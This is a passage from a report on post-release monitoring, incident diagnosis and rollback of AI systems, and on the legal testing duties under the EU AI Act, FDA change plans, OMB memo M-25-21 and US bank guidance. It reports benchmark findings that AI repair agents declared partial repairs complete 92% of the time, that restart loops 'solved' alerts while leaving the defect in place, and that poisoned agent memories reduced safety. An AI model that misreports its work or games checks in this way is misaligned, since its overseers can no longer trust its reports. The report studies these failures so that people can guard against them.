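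*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a harder version of the benchmark, tests whether models can identify the chain of events as well as the cause. On average, 11 leading models found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0%, but correctly traced how it had produced the symptoms in only 61.5%.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a new version of ITBench, IBM's collection of incidents, in May 2026, when the top score was 47%. By late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard was 56.2%. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so naming the true cause and one false one earns 50%. In the May results, longer investigations were not more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro took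 an average of 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored 46%.

In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents repair live systems as well as diagnose them. Across the agents and conditions tested, between 38% and 73% of diagnoses were right. The agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it did not fit. In the runs without distracting minor faults, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the failures but both diagnosed and repaired only 60.7%. About a fifth of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis, which makes a working repair weak evidence that the agent understood the fault.

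A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. For example, a model might restart a service that was failing because it couldn't look up another service's address.

Results can be much better on easier problems. Dhatri C and Yashwanth report in *Executable Ground Truth* that three reasoning models each fixed all five faults in a small test. But an agent with a true success rate of 55% would still fix all five about 5% of the time.

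These benchmarks mostly use faults such as a wrong network port, which software can check. They offer little evidence about whether an agent can work out why a model has become flattering or forgetful.

### What checking a diagnosis costs

*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that has investigated over 1,000 incidents. Its first hypothesis is right about 40% of the time, and its top hypothesis matches a senior engineer's about 80% of the time. If both figures describe the same incidents, the engineers' top hypotheses were right at most 60% of the time, so a hypothesis can match an expert's and still be wrong.

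Mitra reports that Meta's median time from detecting a problem to limiting its harm fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8 in a year, but gives no comparison group, so other improvements may account for some of the drop. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that, in a controlled comparison at Google, showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis reduced the average time to limit an incident's harm by 10%.

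The saving depends on how long a diagnosis takes to check. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to find a cause unaided, and the agent's instant guess is right 40% of the time. If checking the guess takes 10 minutes and a wrong guess is no help, the average time is

10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes.

If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 66 minutes, which is worse than having no agent. The break-even point is 24 minutes of checking. Mitra argues that even a wrong first guess helps, because the agent has already gathered evidence. But a wrong guess can also mislead engineers. Palcuie describes incidents in which Anthropic's servers lose a cache, a store of saved calculations, and have to redo the work. Requests and errors rise together, and Claude repeatedly misdiagnoses the problem as too many people using the service. Palcuie corrected this six or seven times, and warns that a new engineer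 would probably believe it.

The model is cheap compared with an engineer's time. In the *Incident-Arena* tests (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), an attempt cost between $0.81 and $6.27 on average, depending on the model. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour costs $20. The best way to save money is therefore to make answers easy to check. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes that an agent record the evidence for its diagnosis, the alternatives it considered and any remaining contradictions. Meta's agent must link each conclusion to the data behind it or say nothing, and Mitra reports that engineers began to use it much more after Meta introduced this rule.

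### Verifying the repair

Agents often stop too soon. The best agent Fu and colleagues tested completed 64.3% of the repairs. Agents usually made their first correct change within a few minutes, but 41% of the runs that included every necessary change still failed. In some of these, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, and in others it made a further, harmful change. When agents had made only some of the changes a repair needed, they still declared it complete 92% of the time.

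Clearing an alert does not necessarily resolve the problem behind it. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that software could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. For a stricter check, Fu and colleagues kept traffic running for three minutes after the agent finished, then restarted the service or triggered the fault again. They also checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed anything it wasn't supposed to.

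A team repairing an AI system can do much the same. It should rerun the failing cases, run its wider tests for side effects and monitor live outputs for as long as the fault originally took to appear. A ten-minute test will miss a bug that affects only sessions left idle for an hour. The team should also check that the new test for the fault fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one.

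### Automatic rollback or a human decision

A company can let software restore the old version whenever a measure crosses a fixed limit, or it can have a person decide. Automatic rollback is faster, but it also acts on false alarms. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, F the cost of an unnecessary rollback, h the harm a real fault does per hour, w the hours a person takes to decide and R the cost of that person's time. The average cost of each alarm is

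automatic rollback: (1 − p) × F

human decision: p × h × w + R.

A real fault ends in a rollback whether an automated check or a person decides, so the cost of that rollback doesn't affect the comparison between them. For example, an unnecessary rollback of a customer-service assistant might cost $4,000, a real fault $3,000 an hour and a person's time $200. The person might need two hours to decide at night and 15 minutes during the day.

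| Chance that the alarm is right | Automatic rollback | Person at night | Person during the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,200 | $1,400 | $350 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $3,200 | $575 |
| 90% | $400 | $5,600 | $875 |

Automatic rollback is cheaper at night if the alarm is right more than 38% of the time, and during the day if it is right more than 80% of the time.

If an hourly test gives nine false alarms a year and catches three real faults, only a quarter of its alarms are right, so a person should decide whether to roll back. Alarms from tests of a new release are more likely to be right, because faults are more common then. If one release in 20 is faulty, and the test catches 90% of faulty releases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, 83% of its alarms are right. Automatic rollback is then better at any hour than having a person decide.

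These figures assume the person never makes a mistake. If people dismiss one real fault in ten and each dismissed fault runs for another 24 hours, the break-even points fall to 22% at night and 32% during the day. Even the hourly test would then justify automatic rollback at night.

Rollback isn't always safe. In December 2024, Meta reversed a faulty network setting, but this didn't restore normal service because the fault had already left the network in an inconsistent state. Mitra reports that full recovery took several days. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when changes follow one another quickly, restoring an old version may remove security fixes made since. They recommend building in switches that can turn off individual features.

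Google divides authority according to risk. Its agent repairs minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Separate software simulates each action first and sends any that look risky to a person. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that halts everything the agents are doing. This seems a sensible model for other companies, since a false alarm does much less harm when it triggers only a small, reversible action, such as pausing a release at 10% of users.

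### Stopping a release on qualitative grounds

A fixed limit works only for things that somebody measures. No such limit could have stopped the GPT-4o update described earlier, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Somebody therefore needs the authority to halt a release because it seems wrong, before anyone can measure the problem.

One objection to letting testers' judgement override data is that a tester who dislikes a new tone could block an update that most users would prefer, and nobody could prove the tester wrong.

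The objection is much stronger against cancelling an update than against delaying it. Suppose a two-day delay costs $20,000, a bad release costs $500,000 and two days of investigation would reveal whether the concern is right. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a bad release is above 4%. Even an objection from the over-cautious testers in the earlier example, who were right only 18% of the time, would justify it. But if cancelling a good update would lose $300,000 of benefit, cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad release is above 37.5%, so the company would need better evidence than a tester's unease.

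The company's rules can allow a tester to halt a release. The tester should give examples of the problem, and the team should use the pause to build a test or have other people compare the versions without knowing which is which. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date should then decide whether to release the update. If an update has failed a safety test, nobody should be able to release it because they have a good feeling about it.

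### Undoing what a system has learned

A learning system is harder to roll back because restoring an earlier version of its memory also removes anything useful it has learned since. If the bad data is still in the logs, the system may learn the same fault again.

The team should first stop the system from learning. If the fault is in an agent's written memory, the team can delete the bad entry, but it must also find anything the agent derived from that entry. An agent that stored one unsafe script may have copied it into several later skills. This search is practical only if the software records where each entry came from. In the experiment described earlier, telling the agent to be careful with its memories restored only part of the lost safety, so such an instruction is not a reliable substitute for finding and deleting the bad entries.

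Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo. Each training step changes many weights, and later steps start from the changed values, so subtracting the bad step afterwards doesn't give the model that would have existed without it. The dependable method is to return to a copy saved before the bad data arrived and repeat the later training without that data. If a company updates its model every five hours and finds the problem after three days, it has about 14 updates to redo. Some of the later data may also be suspect, because it records how users reacted to the faulty model.

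Training the model further against the bad behaviour takes less work than going back to a saved copy without the fault, but it may suppress the behaviour only in situations like those in the training examples. It's a reasonable stopgap if the team also tests other situations. For a serious fault, going back to the saved copy is safer, so companies should keep copies for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed.

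### When a customer can't roll back the model

A customer of a third-party model can restore its own prompts and software but not the provider's weights. If the provider still offers an older pinned version, the customer can switch to it. Otherwise, the customer can change its prompt, move to another model, turn off the affected feature or send the work to people.

Whether software or a person should decide to switch to an alternative model depends on what has failed. If the provider's service stops responding, software can switch immediately, because failed calls are easy to recognise. If quality falls, a person usually needs to decide, since the alternative may be worse. Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84%, and the alternative scored 86% in its last test. A gain of two points may not be worth the risk of new faults, particularly if the provider is likely to fix the problem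 soon. Switching would make more sense if the alternative had scored 89%, or if the faulty model had begun to give dangerous advice.

The alternative should not be prone to the same failures as the original. Two relays may send requests to the same provider, so a customer that switches between them may get the same faulty model. The tools for handling the emergency also need a separate supplier. Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude when Claude is down and can't be used for the repair, and a customer whose diagnostic agent runs on the failed model would likewise be unable to use that agent. Continuously sending perhaps 1% of ordinary traffic to the alternative would show whether the connection works and the prompts still suit the alternative.

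The customer should send the provider a few reproducible examples with their times and request numbers, because only the provider can repair the model. If the provider announces a fix, the customer should rerun the failing cases and the wider task tests before switching back, because the repaired model is another new version.

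## Legal duties to keep testing after release

A company can usually decide how much to test a released system, but the law limits that choice where a failure could injure people or deprive them of a job, a loan or a public benefit. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that keeps certain products safe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices that contain AI. Federal agencies must follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memo known as M-25-21. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as advice for large banks.

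| Rule | Who tests | What triggers a new assessment | What people do | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system's maker | A substantial change that the maker did not plan at the first assessment | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | Technical file, monitoring plan and automatic logs |
| FDA change plans | The device's maker | A significant change outside the authorised plan | FDA staff review the plan in advance | The plan and the results of its tests |
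| M-25-21 | The agency that uses the AI | A scheduled date or a significant modification | Review the system, hear appeals and sign for the risk | A signed impact assessment |
| Bank guidance | The bank | Performance well outside expectations | Independent experts challenge the model | Validation and monitoring reports |

### The AI Act's rules for systems that change

The Act gives most duties to the system's maker (the "provider") and some to the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). Under Article 15, a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life. If it keeps learning after release, the maker must also remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The lender described earlier faces this risk, because its high charges may cause some of the defaults its model predicts.

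Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice odd behaviour, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments described earlier suggest that knowing about a bias may not be enough to prevent it. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults the overseers miss, but planting known faults to find out would give good evidence of whether the oversight works.

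Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think the system has become a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for finding slow drift, because an employer comparing this year's results with last year's will need the older logs too.

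Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the maker specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in its technical file. A maker of recruitment software could state, for example, that it will retrain the model every month and release a new version only if accuracy for each group of applicants stays within two percentage points of the original model's. For recruitment and credit scoring, the maker carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve such a plan.

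Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written monitoring plan.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed Articles 14, 15 and 26 of the AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

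The amendments did not postpone Articles 43 and 72, or Article 73, which covers incident reports. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applicable to makers of regulated products from 2 August 2026. But it is doubtful whether these duties bind anyone yet, because they apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The amendments also exempt systems on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A maker could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until at least December 2027. Starting to monitor now would still be sensible, because a maker that waits will have no baseline when the duties clearly apply.

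The exemption also gives makers a reason not to update old systems. A company that replaces an ageing model in 2028 may have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems, which it might avoid by keeping the old model. It is unclear how the exemption treats a system that changes in hundreds of small steps, none of which is significant alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

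The amendments also made the monitoring plan more flexible. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first postponed duties apply.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the reporting rules. A maker must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

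| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, such as serious injury | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of the law | 2 days |

These deadlines are short compared with the time it can take to find a fault, as the Anthropic cases described earlier show. The maker may therefore send an incomplete report and complete it later. But the deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they do little to make a company look for problems.

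After reporting, the maker must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later work on the cause. This makes it even more important to save the faulty version before a rollback. An agent that rewrites its own memory can destroy evidence by continuing to run, so its maker should copy the memory as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident.

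Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, reports usually go to the European Commission's AI Office. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft eight weeks after that date.

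### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have to make a new submission to the FDA before they significantly change a device, as McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. They can avoid this by describing future changes and their tests in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers these plans particularly useful for AI devices that makers expect to evolve.

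The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Suppose the maker of breast-screening software expects hospitals to buy a new kind of scanner. Its plan could say that it will collect images from the new scanner with confirmed diagnoses, retrain the model and test it on images not used for training. The maker could release the new version under the plan only if it found at least as many cancers as the original and called back no more than an agreed number of healthy women. A change that made the software look for a second disease would need a new submission, because it would alter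 the device's purpose.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with a change control plan. The software shows nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI devices, the FDA called the maker's use of the plan notable. The approach has since become routine enough for general guidance. Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that the final guidance differs little from the draft, except that it covers all AI and not only machine learning.

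A change control plan applies when the maker changes the device, so it would not by itself have caught the scanner update described earlier, which left the AI model unchanged. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures hospitals and makers rely on, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond. The request did not create any new duties.

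### Does advance approval help or harm patients?

Supporters of change control plans argue that fixed approval keeps better versions from patients. Suppose breast-screening software reads 100,000 scans a month, of which 600 show cancer, and a new version would find 87% of the cancers instead of 85%. If a new submission takes five months, the old version will miss 60 cancers that the new one would have found. China's rule that medical AI must stay locked while in use delays improvements in the same way.

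Opponents can use the same arithmetic to argue that a version that finds 83% of cancers will miss 12 more a month than the old one until somebody notices. The FDA reviews the plan in advance, but the maker runs the tests and judges the results, and it wants to release the update. Simulations by Feng and colleagues also showed that small losses can add up when a plan compares each version only with the one before it.

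Which side is right depends mostly on how good the tests are. Suppose eight of every ten proposed updates improve detection by two points and the other two reduce it by two points. If the agreed test passes 80% of the good updates and 5% of the bad ones, an average of 6.4 good updates and 0.1 bad ones will be released. Releasing the good ones five months early would lead to 384 more cancers being found (6.4 updates × 60 cancers each). The bad ones would lead to 1.2 more missed cancers a month, so they would have to go unnoticed for over 26 years to cancel the benefit.

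But a test can become less reliable if its images no longer resemble those from current scanners. If it passed half of the bad updates, those updates would miss 12 more cancers a month and cancel the benefit in 32 months. A fault could easily last that long if nobody was looking for it, and few AI-based healthcare tools have a plan for surveillance after release. Advance approval therefore seems the better policy, provided that makers test on current data, compare each version with both the original and the previous one, and monitor the results in hospitals.

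### M-25-21 and US federal agencies

OMB memo M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the memo's minimum practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics. Two administrations with very different AI policies have required agencies to manage these risks, so the basic requirement may outlast the current administration.

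Under the memo, monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, its data and the setting in which people use it. That covers most of the kinds of drift described at the start. But agencies have to carry out the necessary tests and human reviews only "where feasible", and the memo sets no sample size or interval.

An agency must also reassess a system after a significant modification, which the memo defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The definition sensibly includes new uses of an unchanged system, but it is partly circular, because an agency often can't know whether an update has made its old test results misleading until it tests again. The safest reading is that every update needs at least a short test, and that a bad result should trigger the full assessment.

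The memo is more specific about human review. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The signature shows who was responsible but doesn't prove that the official understood the risk.

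These practices do not apply to small pilots, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it. The memo gives the public no legal rights, so people harmed by an untested system would need to rely on other laws.

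### Guidance for banks

The April 2026 guidance on model risk, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, replaced rules of thumb that banks had followed since 2011. It advises banks to compare a model's predictions with what later happened, watch for changes in customers and markets, and adjust or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected. It also describes "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model throughout its life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Any company could use these three criteria to judge whether its human reviewers have a real role.

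The guidance has two large weaknesses. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about their loans. Each bank has to work out its own suitable controls for such systems. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about these kinds of AI.

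### When the model's provider makes the change

All these rules work best when the organisation with the duty to test also controls the model. Suppose a company sells recruitment software built on another company's language model. Under the AI Act, the software company is the maker of a high-risk system, so it must monitor performance and arrange a new assessment after a substantial change that it did not plan. If the model's provider replaces the weights, the software may change substantially without its maker knowing. The maker also can't specify the change in advance, because the provider decides what it will be.

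The US rules have similar gaps. An FDA plan covers only changes the device's maker described, so it would not cover a silent update to a third-party model inside the device. The bank guidance accepts that sellers may keep their code, data and methods secret, but still advises banks to monitor the models they buy. M-25-21 is more practical. It tells agencies that can't inspect a model before release to query it and observe the outputs, or to give the seller test data and obtain the results. Querying the model is better for repeated tests, because a seller that holds the test data could train on it. The memo advises agencies to check that sellers are not doing this.

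The amended AI Act comes closest to closing the gap. Article 25 requires the maker and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The amendments name AI models and allow fines for breaking this rule. But Article 25 is among the postponed articles, and it doesn't require a supplier to announce every change.

Makers should therefore ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice before any change to the weights, numerical precision, system prompt or serving software, and to keep the old version available long enough for a paired test. The contract should also name someone at the provider who must answer urgent questions within a day, because the shortest deadline for an incident report is two days.

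A small company may not be able to get such terms, but it can still run the cheap change-detection tests described earlier. It should keep the dated results even when they show no change, because they may be its only evidence that it was monitoring the model before something went wrong.
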